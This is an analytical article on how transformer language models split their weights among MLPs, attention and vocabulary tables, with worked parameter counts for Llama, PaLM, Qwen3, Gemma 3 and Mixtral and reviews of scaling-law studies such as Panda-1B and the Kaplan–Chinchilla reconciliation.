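The smallest Llama 3 model keeps Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks and width of 4,096. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists an MLP hidden width of 14,336, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 128,000 for this model. The MLP has an expansion ratio of 3.5, so its three matrices have 10.5d² weights. Four query heads share each key-value head, so attention has 2.5d² weights.

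| Part of Llama 3 8B | Formula | Weights | Share of all stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 32 × 2d² | 1,073,741,824 | 13.4% |
| Key and value matrices | 32 × 0.5d² | 268,435,456 | 3.3% |
| MLP matrices | 32 × 10.5d² | 5,637,144,576 | 70.2% |
| Two vocabulary tables | 2 × 128,000 × d | 1,048,576,000 | 13.1% |
| Normalization | 65 × d | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Total | | 8,028,164,096 | 100% |

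The MLPs have 10.5 parts in 13 of the block weights, or 81%, but only 70% of all weights. (The released model has 256 extra vocabulary entries for special tokens. They add 2.1 million weights, too few to matter here.)

The larger vocabulary accounts for most of the growth from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B. Of the net increase of 1.29 billion weights, 0.79 billion is in the vocabulary tables. The MLPs gained 1.31 billion weights and attention lost 0.81 billion, so the blocks grew by only 0.50 billion.

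Sharing keys reduced the cache to a quarter of its size, so each token adds 65,536 numbers instead of 262,144. At the longest context Llama 3 supports, about 131,000 tokens, the cache takes up 17 gigabytes, roughly as much as the weights. Without sharing, it would take up 69 gigabytes.

### Shared keys or a wider MLP?

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same width and number of blocks, so it is easy to calculate the effect of each change alone. The table gives the MLP share of the non-embedding weights.

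| | Hidden width 11,008 | Hidden width 14,336 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 key-value heads | 67% (Llama 2 7B) | 72% |
| 8 key-value heads | 76% | 81% (Llama 3 8B) |

Sharing keys has the larger effect, adding 8 or 9 percentage points to the MLP's share, compared with 4 to 6 for widening the MLP. The exact figures depend on which change comes first. In either order, sharing keys multiplies the MLP-to-attention ratio by 1.6 and widening the MLP multiplies it by 1.3, which together raise it from 2.0 to 4.2.

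Llama 3 8B's hidden width is 1.30 times Llama 2 7B's. Touvron and colleagues had used the same factor to make up for the parameters that grouped-query attention removes, so the wider MLP may be a by-product of sharing keys rather than a separate decision to favor MLPs. However, a hidden width of 13,056 would have been enough to keep the block at its old size, with 79% of its parameters in the MLP. The remaining 1,280 units made the block 8% larger and raised the MLP's share by less than two percentage points.

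Llama 3 70B has the same expansion ratio as the 8B model, 3.5, and shares each key-value head among eight query heads. Its MLPs have 82% of the non-embedding weights. The 405B model has a slightly lower ratio, 3.25, but shares each key-value head among 16 query heads, so its MLPs also have 82%. Vocabulary tables make up a much smaller share of the weights in these two models than in the 8B model, so the MLPs still have 80% and 81% of all weights, respectively.

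### PaLM 540B and Qwen3-0.6B

Google's PaLM 540B, from 2022, has 118 blocks of width d = 18,432. Its MLPs include the third matrix but keep a hidden width of 4d, so each has 12d² weights. With ordinary attention, the MLP share would already be 75%.

Attention in PaLM is also unusually small. Its 48 heads of size 256 have a combined width of 12,288, two thirds of the model's width, which raises the MLP share to 82%. All 48 heads also share one set of keys and values, which reduces attention to 1.36d² parameters per layer and raises the MLP share to 90%.

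*Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of architectures, lists a vocabulary of 256,000 and a single table for input and output. With that table, the model has 540.35 billion weights, consistent with its name, and 89% of them are in the MLPs. According to Pope and colleagues, multi-query attention allows contexts up to 32 times longer. That was a good reason to use it, regardless of its effect on the parameter count.

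Qwen3-0.6B, a small model Alibaba released in 2025, goes in the opposite direction even though it has a gated MLP and shared keys. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 blocks, 16 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a tied vocabulary table of 151,669 rows. The model has a width of 1,024, a hidden width of 3,072 and a head size of 128.

Sixteen heads of that size have a combined width of 2,048, twice the width of the model. The query and output matrices have 4d² weights, the same multiple of d² as all the attention matrices in a GPT-3 block, and the key and value matrices add 2d². The MLP has 9d², or 60% of the block. If the heads' combined width had equaled the model's, the MLP's share would have been 75%. The vocabulary table has 26% of all weights, so the MLPs have only 44% of the model's 0.60 billion parameters.

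### A dense model from 2026

Many of the large open models of 2026 are mixtures of experts, but developers still release dense ones, such as Domyn Edge in October 2026. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, it has 36 blocks of width 2,560, a SwiGLU hidden width of 9,728, and a tied vocabulary table of 115,272 rows. It has 3.93 billion weights in total, which matches the gallery's figure.

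The model has 24 local blocks, in which each token attends to at most 1,024 tokens, and 12 global blocks, in which each token can attend to all earlier ones. The attention heads have size 64 in the local blocks and 256 in the global ones. Every block has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so attention has 2d² weights in a local block and 8d² in a global one. The MLP has 11.4d² weights in every block, so MLPs hold 85% of the weights in a local block, 59% in a global block and 74% over the whole model.

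Attention in Domyn Edge averages 4d² parameters per block, the same as in GPT-3, despite the shared keys. Domyn Edge's higher MLP share comes entirely from its gated MLP, which has a hidden width of 3.8d, well above 8d/3.

In the table below, "head width" is the combined width of the query heads divided by the model width, and "sharing" is the number of query heads per key-value head.

| Model | Expansion ratio | Head width | Sharing | MLP ÷ d² | Attention ÷ d² | MLP share, non-embedding | MLP share, all stored |
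|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (plain MLP) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 66% |
| PaLM 540B | 4 | 0.67 | 48 | 12 | 1.36 | 90% | 89% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.69 | 1 | 1 | 8.06 | 4 | 67% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 81% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.5 | 1 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.25 | 82% | 80% |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.25 | 1 | 16 | 9.75 | 2.13 | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 60% | 44% |
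| Domyn Edge | 3.8 | 0.8 or 3.2 | 4 | 11.4 | 4 (average) | 74% | 68% |

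## Panda-1B and the search for the best division

In the dense models counted so far, MLPs have between 60% and 90% of the non-embedding weights. This doesn't seem to be the best division for predicting text, at least in small models. In the most direct test, which held the number of weights fixed, models with about half of them in attention did slightly better. A better reason for large MLPs is probably that they make a model cheaper to run.

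### The U-shaped curve

In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dense models with 80 million to 3 billion non-embedding weights. The models follow the design of Llama 3.2, Meta's family of small models with gated MLPs and shared keys. At each size, the models had the same number of blocks but differed in width and in the MLP-to-attention ratio r.

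To lower r without changing a model's size, the researchers added attention heads and narrowed the MLPs. Two of their models had 80 million weights and a width of 768. One had 4 query heads and an MLP hidden width of 2,688, so r was 12.6. The other had 48 query heads and a hidden width of 256, so r was 0.1. Changing the number of heads let them vary r while keeping the model width fixed, whereas Kaplan and colleagues changed both.

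The loss traced a U-shaped curve as r increased, at all three of the smaller sizes (80, 145 and 297 million). Models with very small MLPs did worse, and so did models with very little attention. Bian and colleagues fitted the curve with this factor:

b₀ + b₁·log r + b₂/r

The b₂/r term grows quickly as the MLPs shrink, and the b₁·log r term grows slowly as attention shrinks. The predicted loss is the product of the factor containing these terms, a similar factor for width, and the best loss expected at that model size.

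The curve is lowest where its slope is zero. With the natural logarithm, the slope is b₁/r − b₂/r², which is zero at r = b₂/b₁. The fit to the three smaller sizes gave b₁ = 0.0063 and b₂ = 0.0065, so the best r is about 1.03, which is an MLP share of 51%.

The same coefficients show how much other divisions should cost:

| Ratio r | MLP share, non-embedding | Predicted loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
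| 0.5 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1.03 | 51% | 0% |
| 2 (as in GPT-3) | 67% | 0.3% |
| 4.2 (as in Llama 3 8B) | 81% | 1.0% |
| 4.8 (as in Llama-3.2-1B) | 83% | 1.2% |

Any MLP share from 43% to 60% comes within 0.1% of the curve's minimum, so the exact figure of 51% means little. The formula is also unreliable for extreme divisions, because the fit leaves out ratios below 0.5 and above 5. Including them made its predictions worse.

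### Testing the prediction

Bian and colleagues then trained Panda-1B, a model with about a billion non-embedding weights and close to the predicted best shape. For comparison, they trained the Llama-3.2-1B design from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. Meta's released model was trained differently, so its scores are not comparable. They repeated the comparison at 3 billion weights. The Surefire models in the table are variants they chose for speed. Accuracy is the average over nine tests, and speed is in tokens per second on an Nvidia H200 processor handling 128 texts at once.

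| Design | Width | r | MLP share, non-embedding | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 4.8 | 83% | 4 | 2.803 | 54.9% | 9,306 |
| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 1.07 | 52% | 4 | 2.782 | 57.0% | 6,218 |
| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 3.6 | 78% | 9 | 2.804 | 55.4% | 11,283 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 2.625 | 61.9% | 4,311 |
| Panda-3B | 4,096 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 2.619 | 62.5% | 3,335 |
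| Surefire-3B | 4,096 | 1 | 50% | 7 | 2.620 | 62.6% | 4,842 |

(The paper's tables disagree on the ratio for Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 in one and 4.8 in another. Its MLPs have 8d² weights per block and its attention has 2.67d², so 3 is correct.)

Panda-1B had the lowest loss of the billion-weight models in the study, 0.75% below the Llama design. Its accuracy was 2.1 points higher, and it did better on eight of the nine tests. More than a third of the total gain came from CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, where accuracy rose from 48.7% to 55.3%. At 3 billion weights the CoQA gain was only 0.1 points, although attention might help a model look things up in a passage.

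The overall gain was also smaller at 3 billion weights, where accuracy rose by 0.6 points and loss fell by 0.2%. The paper does not report how much the loss varies between repeated runs, and a second run could easily narrow a gap of 0.006.

Panda-1B is 25% wider than the Llama design, so its gain may not come from the ratio alone. Surefire-1B is some evidence that the ratio matters more than width, because it is as wide as Panda-1B but has a ratio of 3.6, and its loss is no lower than the Llama design's. But Surefire-1B also shares each key-value head among more query heads, which could have raised its loss.

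The best ratio may rise with size. When Bian and colleagues refitted the formula using only their billion-weight models, it predicted the losses at 3 billion weights more accurately, and the best r rose to 1.23, an MLP share of 55%. They trained a second 3-billion-weight model with that ratio, and it reached a loss of 2.606, clearly better than Panda-3B's 2.619, with the same average accuracy. Judging by its dimensions, the second model has about 2% more weights than Panda-3B, which probably explains a small part of the improvement. In the refitted formula, more than half of the second model's predicted advantage over the Llama design comes from its width rather than its ratio.

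### Why designers may still prefer large MLPs

Panda-1B and the Llama design have the same number of non-embedding weights, but Panda-1B takes more computation to train and to run. It has 72 query heads instead of 32, so comparing tokens takes more work, and its greater width makes the output matrix larger. At the training length of 2,048 tokens, these differences add up to about 12% more computation per token.

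That is roughly enough to cancel the benefit. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, lowering the loss by 0.75% takes about 10% more parameters, so a Llama-style model with 10% more weights might have done about as well for the same training cost.

The difference is larger when the model generates text. Panda-1B has 18 key-value heads per layer and the Llama design has 8, so each token adds 36,864 numbers to the cache instead of 16,384. For 128 texts of 5,120 tokens each, at two bytes per number, the cache takes up 48 gigabytes instead of 21. In the speed test, which used texts of this length, Panda-1B generated a third fewer tokens per second.

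In general, moving weights from attention to the MLPs at a fixed model size leaves fewer heads, which reduces the work of comparing tokens and shrinks the cache. Bian and colleagues confirmed this by measuring speed at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights with the width and the degree of sharing held constant. Models with a higher ratio of MLP to attention weights were faster at all three sizes. Wider models were faster too, because each head has more weights in a wider model, so the same number of attention weights makes fewer heads.

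A designer who expects a model to serve many users could reasonably accept a 1% higher loss for this speed, but large MLPs aren't the only way to get it.

### The Surefire models

To find the Surefire designs, Bian and colleagues looked for the fastest shapes with a predicted loss no higher than that of the Llama design, then tried different degrees of key sharing. They compared the results with the Llama designs on two Nvidia processors, the A100 and the newer H200, using two serving packages, vLLM and SGLang, and four batch sizes. The Surefire models were faster in 31 of the 32 comparisons, and in the other, Surefire-3B was 2% slower. The largest gain on the A100 was 42%, with vLLM, and the largest on the H200 was 47%, with SGLang.

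These gains come mainly from sharing keys and values among more query heads. Surefire-1B has 36 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, which halves the cache compared with the Llama design. Large MLPs don't explain the gains, since both Surefire models have a lower MLP-to-attention ratio than the Llama design of the same size.

Surefire-3B shows that an even division did not have to make a model of this size slow. It has the same width and the same even division as Panda-3B, but seven query heads share each key-value head instead of three. It is 45% faster than Panda-3B, with a loss only 0.001 higher. It is also 12% faster than the Llama design, which has three quarters of its non-embedding weights in MLPs.

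It isn't clear how far this generalizes. In the small models, loss varied irregularly with the degree of sharing, so Bian and colleagues left sharing out of their formula and searched for a good value each time.

### ShishuLM: attention only in the lower layers

The Panda models have more attention in every block. Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, instead removed attention entirely from the upper layers. They cite research suggesting that the lower layers of a transformer combine information from different tokens, while the upper layers mostly refine the prediction. If that is right, attention in the upper layers is largely wasted.

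ShishuLM is based on MobileLLM, a family of small models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing attention from the upper blocks without other changes made the models worse. Adding MLPs at the top to restore roughly the original size made up for the loss, as long as at least half of the attention layers remained. Keeping about two thirds worked best. For example, the billion-parameter MobileLLM has 54 ordinary blocks, and its ShishuLM counterpart has 36 ordinary blocks followed by 23 MLPs without attention.

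Each model in the table trained on 50 billion tokens. The MLP shares follow from the published dimensions.

| Size | MLP share, MobileLLM | MLP share, ShishuLM | Perplexity, MobileLLM | Perplexity, ShishuLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 75% | 83% | 14.55 | 14.44 |
| 350 million | 75% | 83% | 12.49 | 12.60 |
| 600 million | 75% | 84% | 11.70 | 11.65 |
| 1 billion | 77% | 85% | 11.03 | 11.03 |
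| 1.5 billion | 77% | 85% | 10.67 | 10.54 |

The MLP shares here are shares of the non-embedding weights. ShishuLM had lower perplexity than the MobileLLM baseline at three sizes, higher at one and the same at one. Its average accuracy on eight tests was higher at every size, by 3.7 points at 125 million parameters and by less than a point at the others. Most of the 3.7-point gain came from a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which the baseline scored 38%, worse than guessing.

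The abstract reports up to 5 times the throughput, but the detailed measurements show 1.3 to 2.7 times. This is still a large gain, with no visible loss of quality. Part of it comes from the cache, which is about a third smaller because the model has a third fewer attention layers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the U-shaped curve if only the ratio matters. In the billion-parameter model, r rises from 3.4 to 5.5, slightly outside the range of the fit. The formula from the smaller models would predict a loss about 0.6% higher, or a perplexity of about 11.2 instead of 11.03, but the perplexity did not change. The likely explanation is that it also matters which blocks contain the attention. Bian and colleagues gave every block the same division, so their curve describes the best uniform model, and a non-uniform one can have larger MLPs without doing worse.

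Other researchers have found that uneven designs can do better. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that concentrating the MLP weights in some layers often beat spreading them evenly, but concentrating them in very few layers did not. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) found that models whose width changes from layer to layer outperformed uniform models of the same size, at sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters.

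### Later tests

The Panda results cover dense models of at most 3 billion weights, tested straight after pretraining. Bian and colleagues did not check whether the advantage remains after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They also did not fit a law for mixtures of experts, but *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) addresses that case.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly. In the nearest check, Liao and colleagues compared two conventional models with 403 million weights. One had the usual hidden width of 4d and an r of 3. The other had a larger d, a hidden width of 1.5d and an r of about 1.1, and its loss was lower. This agrees with the Panda result but has the same weakness, because the width and the ratio changed together. Liao and colleagues also froze the output matrix, which developers normally train.

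Liao and colleagues found no clear advantage for smaller MLPs with ordinary training. Three models with hidden widths below 4d reached a quality similar to that of the standard model but took 3% to 12% more computation to train. Their perplexity on two sets of factual questions was 1% to 3% worse.

The most extreme test is to use no MLPs. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model made of 20 attention layers with a standard four-block model whose MLPs held 80% of its non-embedding weights. Both models had 24 million total parameters and trained on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text. The standard model's loss was only 0.006 (0.27%) lower. On ordinary web text, with less training, the gap was 0.04.

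The formula for the U-shaped curve predicts an enormous loss here, because b₂/r grows without limit as r approaches zero. But Bian and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed, while Ndubuaku and colleagues used the saved weights for extra attention layers. A weight-for-weight comparison therefore depends heavily on what else the designer may change.

The attention-only model nearly tied the standard model, but it used about twice as much computation per token. When Ndubuaku and colleagues gave both designs the same training computation, the standard model could have 43 million parameters, and its loss was 0.26 lower, more than ten times the gap between Panda-1B and the Llama design. In these small models, the advantage of MLPs came much less from what each weight could do than from how many weights the same computation could train.

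## Gemma 3 270M, where the vocabulary outweighs the layers

Gemma 3 270M is a small language model that Google released in August 2025 for narrow tasks and use on phones. Its blocks have ordinary proportions, with 71% of their weights in MLPs. But its vocabulary table is larger than all the blocks together, so the MLPs hold only 26% of the whole model's weights.

### Counting the model

The model has 18 blocks of width 640 and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Each block has four query heads of size 256, which share one key head and one value head, and a gated MLP with a hidden width of 2,048.

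| Part of Gemma 3 270M | Formula | Weights | Share of all stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 262,144 × d | 167,772,160 | 62.6% |
| Attention matrices | 18 × 4d² | 29,491,200 | 11.0% |
| MLP matrices | 18 × 9.6d² | 70,778,880 | 26.4% |
| Total | | 268,042,240 | 100% |

Normalization adds less than 0.1 million weights. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) gives 170 million weights for the embeddings and 100 million for the blocks, which agrees with this count. The model must have a gated MLP, because a plain one would leave only 77 million weights in the blocks, and a tied vocabulary table, because a second table would bring the total to 436 million.

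In an online discussion titled *head_dim in config*, a user asks why the head size is 256 when the model's width of 640 divided by four heads is 160. As in Qwen3-0.6B, the heads' combined width is larger than the model's, in this case 1.6 times as large. With heads of size 160, the blocks would have only 89 million weights.

### Why the table's share falls as models grow

Take a tied table of V × d weights, V being the vocabulary size, and blocks of c × d² weights each. Dividing everything by d gives the table's share of the model:

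Table share = V / (V + c × layers × d)

The embedding table has more parameters than the blocks whenever the vocabulary size V is larger than c × layers × d. For Gemma 3 270M, that product is 13.6 × 18 × 640 = 156,672, well below its vocabulary size of 262,144. If a model has a separate output matrix, V becomes 2V wherever it appears.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of width d = 768, a plain MLP with a hidden width of 4d, and a vocabulary of 50,257. Each block has about 12d² weights, so the blocks hold 12 × 12 × 768², or 84.9 million. The embedding table holds 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, which is 31% of the total. Untying the table would add another 38.6 million weights and raise its share to 48%.

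The table below leaves out position tables, biases and normalization.

| Model | Vocabulary | c × layers × d | Table share, tied | Table share if untied | MLP share, non-embedding | MLP share, all stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 262,144 | 156,672 | 63% | 77% | 71% | 26% |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 110,592 | 31% | 48% | 67% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,144 | 4,761,600 | 5% | 10% | 84% | 80% |
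| GPT-3 | 50,257 | 14,155,776 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 67% | 66% |

Gemma 3 27B has essentially the same vocabulary as the 270M model, but its embedding table holds only a twentieth of its weights. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their blocks grow roughly with the cube of the width, while the table grows only in proportion to the width. In a series of models trained for *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), the vocabulary stays at 128,000 while the width rises from 640 to 4,096 and the number of blocks from 5 to 32. The table grows 6.4-fold and the blocks about 260-fold, so the table's share of the weights falls from 77% to 7.5%.

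### What a large vocabulary buys

A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, and each token saved is one less pass through all the blocks. On English web text, *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu, 2026) measured an average of 4.00 characters per token with a vocabulary of 8,192 and 5.19 with 262,144, or 23% fewer tokens. Doubling the vocabulary again gained only another 0.6%.

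Most of the computation that a large vocabulary adds is in the output matrix, because the model has to compute a score for every vocabulary item each time it generates a token. Tying the input and output matrices reduces storage but doesn't reduce this computation, so in Gemma 3 270M the shared table accounts for 63% of the multiplications with weights for each generated token.

The processor must also read the whole output matrix from memory at each step, although it can use one read for many texts at once. Mittal and colleagues timed a small model on an Nvidia A100. A vocabulary of 32,768 was fastest for one text at a time, and 524,288 was fastest for 64 or more at once. A phone usually handles one text at a time, so speed is probably not why Gemma 3 270M has such a large vocabulary.

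Another reason for the large vocabulary, according to Lacombe and Kenealy, is that it lets the model handle specific and rare tokens, which makes the model a good base for fine-tuning in particular domains and languages. Keeping the same tokenizer as the larger Gemma models may also be a reason.

Pretraining results don't clearly show the benefit for rare tokens. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a larger vocabulary lowers the loss on frequent words but worsens errors on rare tokens. Enlarging the rest of the model also helps mainly with frequent words, but it doesn't worsen errors on rare tokens. These results don't cover fine-tuning, the use Google intended.

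*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-2 models with 85, 302 and 708 million non-embedding weights, each trained on 80 billion tokens with vocabularies from 32,768 to 2,097,152. At all three sizes, predictions improved as the vocabulary grew, then got worse. One likely cause is that each token in a very large vocabulary seldom appears, so its row in the embedding table gets few updates.

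In shorter runs, Mittal and colleagues found that vocabulary size had almost no effect on quality. They tested six vocabularies with the same 37.7 million block weights, so the total rose from 47 million to 307 million. The MLPs' share of all weights, including the embedding tables, fell from 53% to 8%, but the loss per byte of text varied by less than 2%.

### Should larger models have larger vocabularies?

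The best-known study of this question is by Tao and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*. They trained six groups of models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-embedding weights, N. Within each group only the vocabulary varied, from about 4,000 to 96,000 tokens, and they compared models at equal training computation, which they estimate as

C ≈ 6 × (N + V·d) × H × f(V)

Here H is the length of the training text in characters and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. A larger vocabulary raises the first factor and lowers f(V), so the best size balances more compute per token against fewer tokens.

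Tao and colleagues estimated the best size in three ways: from the best run at each budget, from the derivative of the formula above, and from a formula fitted to the loss. The estimates agreed closely. The best number of vocabulary weights grows roughly as N^0.83, so a model with twice as many block weights should have a table about 1.8 times as large.

"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" predicts a best vocabulary of 37,000 to 43,000 tokens for a model with 3 billion non-embedding weights, 212,000 to 231,000 for 70 billion, and 356,000 to 389,000 for 300 billion. Llama 2 70B, with 32,000 tokens, had about a seventh of the predicted best. Although the recommended vocabulary grows with model size, its embedding table shrinks relative to the layers, from about 4% of their weights at 3 billion to 2% at 300 billion. At Gemma 3 270M's size, the same trend gives a vocabulary of 12,000 to 14,000 tokens,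 about a twentieth of the actual one.

"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" tested its predictions on models with 2.87 billion non-embedding weights. With the amount of training text the paper considered optimal for the compute budget, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 35,000 tokens raised average accuracy on seven tests from 47.9% to 48.5%. With much more text, enlarging it from 32,000 to 43,000 raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.6%. These gains are small and come from one model per vocabulary, and the error on some individual tests was more than one point.

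Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on the exact numbers. Loss per token is not comparable between vocabularies of different sizes, because predicting the next token is harder when there are more to choose from. Tao and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss of a simple model that uses only each token's frequency. To support this measure, they cited its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which measures loss per unit of text.

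Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this correlation comes almost entirely from large models doing better than small ones on both measures. It falls to 0.057 when the differences between model sizes are removed. In the same runs, the adjusted loss is lowest with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on model size, while bits per character is always lowest at 96,256, the largest vocabulary tested.

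Bits per character also favors some vocabulary sizes over others. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that even among untrained models, the closely related bits per byte favors a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text. They also report that the vocabulary size Tao and colleagues tested at 2.87 billion weights came from a units error in the released code.

Limisiewicz and colleagues separated the effect of longer tokens from that of a larger table. They disabled 90% of a 128,000-token vocabulary but kept the table the same size, which shortened the average token from 4.57 bytes to 3.71. At the smallest training budget for these models, the full vocabulary was clearly better, at 1.064 bits per byte against 1.082. At a budget 200 times larger, the reduced vocabulary was very slightly better, at 0.847 against 0.848. They suggest that Tao and colleagues found small vocabularies best for small models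 because the table takes up so much of a small model's computation.

So a large vocabulary is practical in a large model, and shorter sequences are a good reason to use one. The evidence that it also improves text prediction is weak, and the 0.83 exponent is not reliable enough for choosing a vocabulary size.

### How the table helped produce two scaling laws

Whether to count the embedding table also affected a much more important question, how to divide training computation between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training computation. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found C^0.50. With ten times the computation, the model should be 5.4 times larger and the text 1.9 times longer under the first law, while both should grow 3.2 times under the second.

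The earlier scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, while the usual rule of thumb, from the Chinchilla study, is about 20.

Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of both model size and computation, and many of their models were small enough for it to matter. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song work out the consequences. For models with a fixed ratio of width to depth, the table grows with the cube root of the block weights N:

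Total weights = N + ωN^(1/3)

Fitting ω to the Chinchilla models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000, gives 47,491. With that value, the embedding table and the blocks are the same size when each has about 10 million weights.

A simple calculation shows how this distorts the exponent. Suppose the Chinchilla law is right, so that total weights and text should grow at the same rate. In very small models the table is nearly the whole model, so doubling the total means doubling the width, which multiplies the block weights by eight. The text doubles as well, so the computation C, counted without the table, rises 16-fold. Since 8 = 16^0.75, the best model size seems to grow as C^0.75, close to Kaplan and colleagues' result. In very large models, doubling the total doubles the block weights, and the exponent is 0.50 again.

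Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla study's formula for the loss to simulate the full range of Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes, from about 790 non-embedding weights to 1.58 billion. Leaving the embedding table out of the count gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published fit of the formula they used. They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total weights. Those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it. Pearce and Song conclude that the two studies disagree mainly because Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of the count and used small models.

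Porian and colleagues attribute less of the discrepancy to counting. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' study with models of 5 to 901 million weights on two datasets, then corrected its methods one at a time, starting from its raw exponent of 0.88. The better-known 0.73 already includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates.

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
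|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output matrix counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the output matrix is the largest single cause of the change on both datasets, accounting for 48% of the total on the first and 38% on the second. But most of the change comes from how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models.

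One problem was the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the optimal training run for some small ones. Small models therefore needed extra text to get through it, which made the optimal amount of text seem to grow too slowly with the budget. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. The Chinchilla study had attributed the discrepancy to learning-rate decay, but correcting the decay made little difference, and the final row matches the Chinchilla exponent without any decay.

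The two reconciliations are compatible, since Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73 rather than 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer settings but restored the long warmup and left out the output matrix, they got 0.717. Their step-by-step experiments are better evidence for the size of the counting effect than Pearce and Song's simulation, which does not model the warmup.

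Pearce and Song recommend counting all weights, while Porian and colleagues include the output matrix but not the input table. In an untied model, the second count is closer to the arithmetic the model performs, because of the two, only the output matrix is used in a multiplication. In a tied model like Gemma 3 270M, one table serves as both, so the two counts are the same.

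## Stored and active weights in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores 671 billion weights. Most of its MLPs are mixtures of experts, so it uses only about 37 billion of those weights for any one token. MLPs hold 98% of the stored weights and 66% of the active ones, and the active share is nearly the same as GPT-3's.

### How a router works

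Mixtral 8x7B, an early open mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in place of the MLP in each of its 32 blocks. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe what happens to each token:

1. A small matrix, the router, turns the token's vector into eight scores, one per expert.
2. The layer keeps the two highest scores and skips the other six experts entirely.
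3. A softmax function turns the two scores into proportions that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The two remaining experts process the vector, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions.

The router itself is tiny. In Mixtral it has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights per block, while each expert has 176 million.

Multiplying the g·m of one expert by the number of experts an MoE block stores gives the count for stored weights, and multiplying it by the number the block uses for each token gives the count for active weights. Attention adds the same amount to both counts. A designer can therefore add experts without adding work for each token, apart from computing a few more router scores.

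Jiang and colleagues looked for specialization by subject among Mixtral's experts and did not find it. The router distributed LaTeX scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in nearly the same way, and only a synthetic mathematics dataset had a slightly different distribution. Routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text than on its topic. For instance, indentation in code always went to the same experts. In a middle layer, two consecutive tokens also had the same top-scoring expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

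### Why eight "7B" experts make 47 billion weights

Mixtral 8x7B has the same architecture as Mistral 7B, except that each block has eight MLPs, called experts, instead of one. The experts in a block share one attention layer, and the whole model shares one pair of vocabulary tables, so the total is less than the 56 billion parameters the name suggests. The name has misled people: *Aurora* (2023), a paper on teaching Mixtral to chat in Chinese, describes the model as eight experts with 7 billion parameters each.

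Mixtral's blocks have the same dimensions as Llama 3 8B's, so attention has 2.5d² weights and each expert has 10.5d². The counts below are in billions.

| Part | Mistral 7B | Mixtral, stored | Mixtral, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 5.64 | 45.10 | 11.27 |
| Attention | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Two vocabulary tables | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total | 7.24 | 46.70 | 12.88 |
| MLP share of the total | 78% | 97% | 88% |

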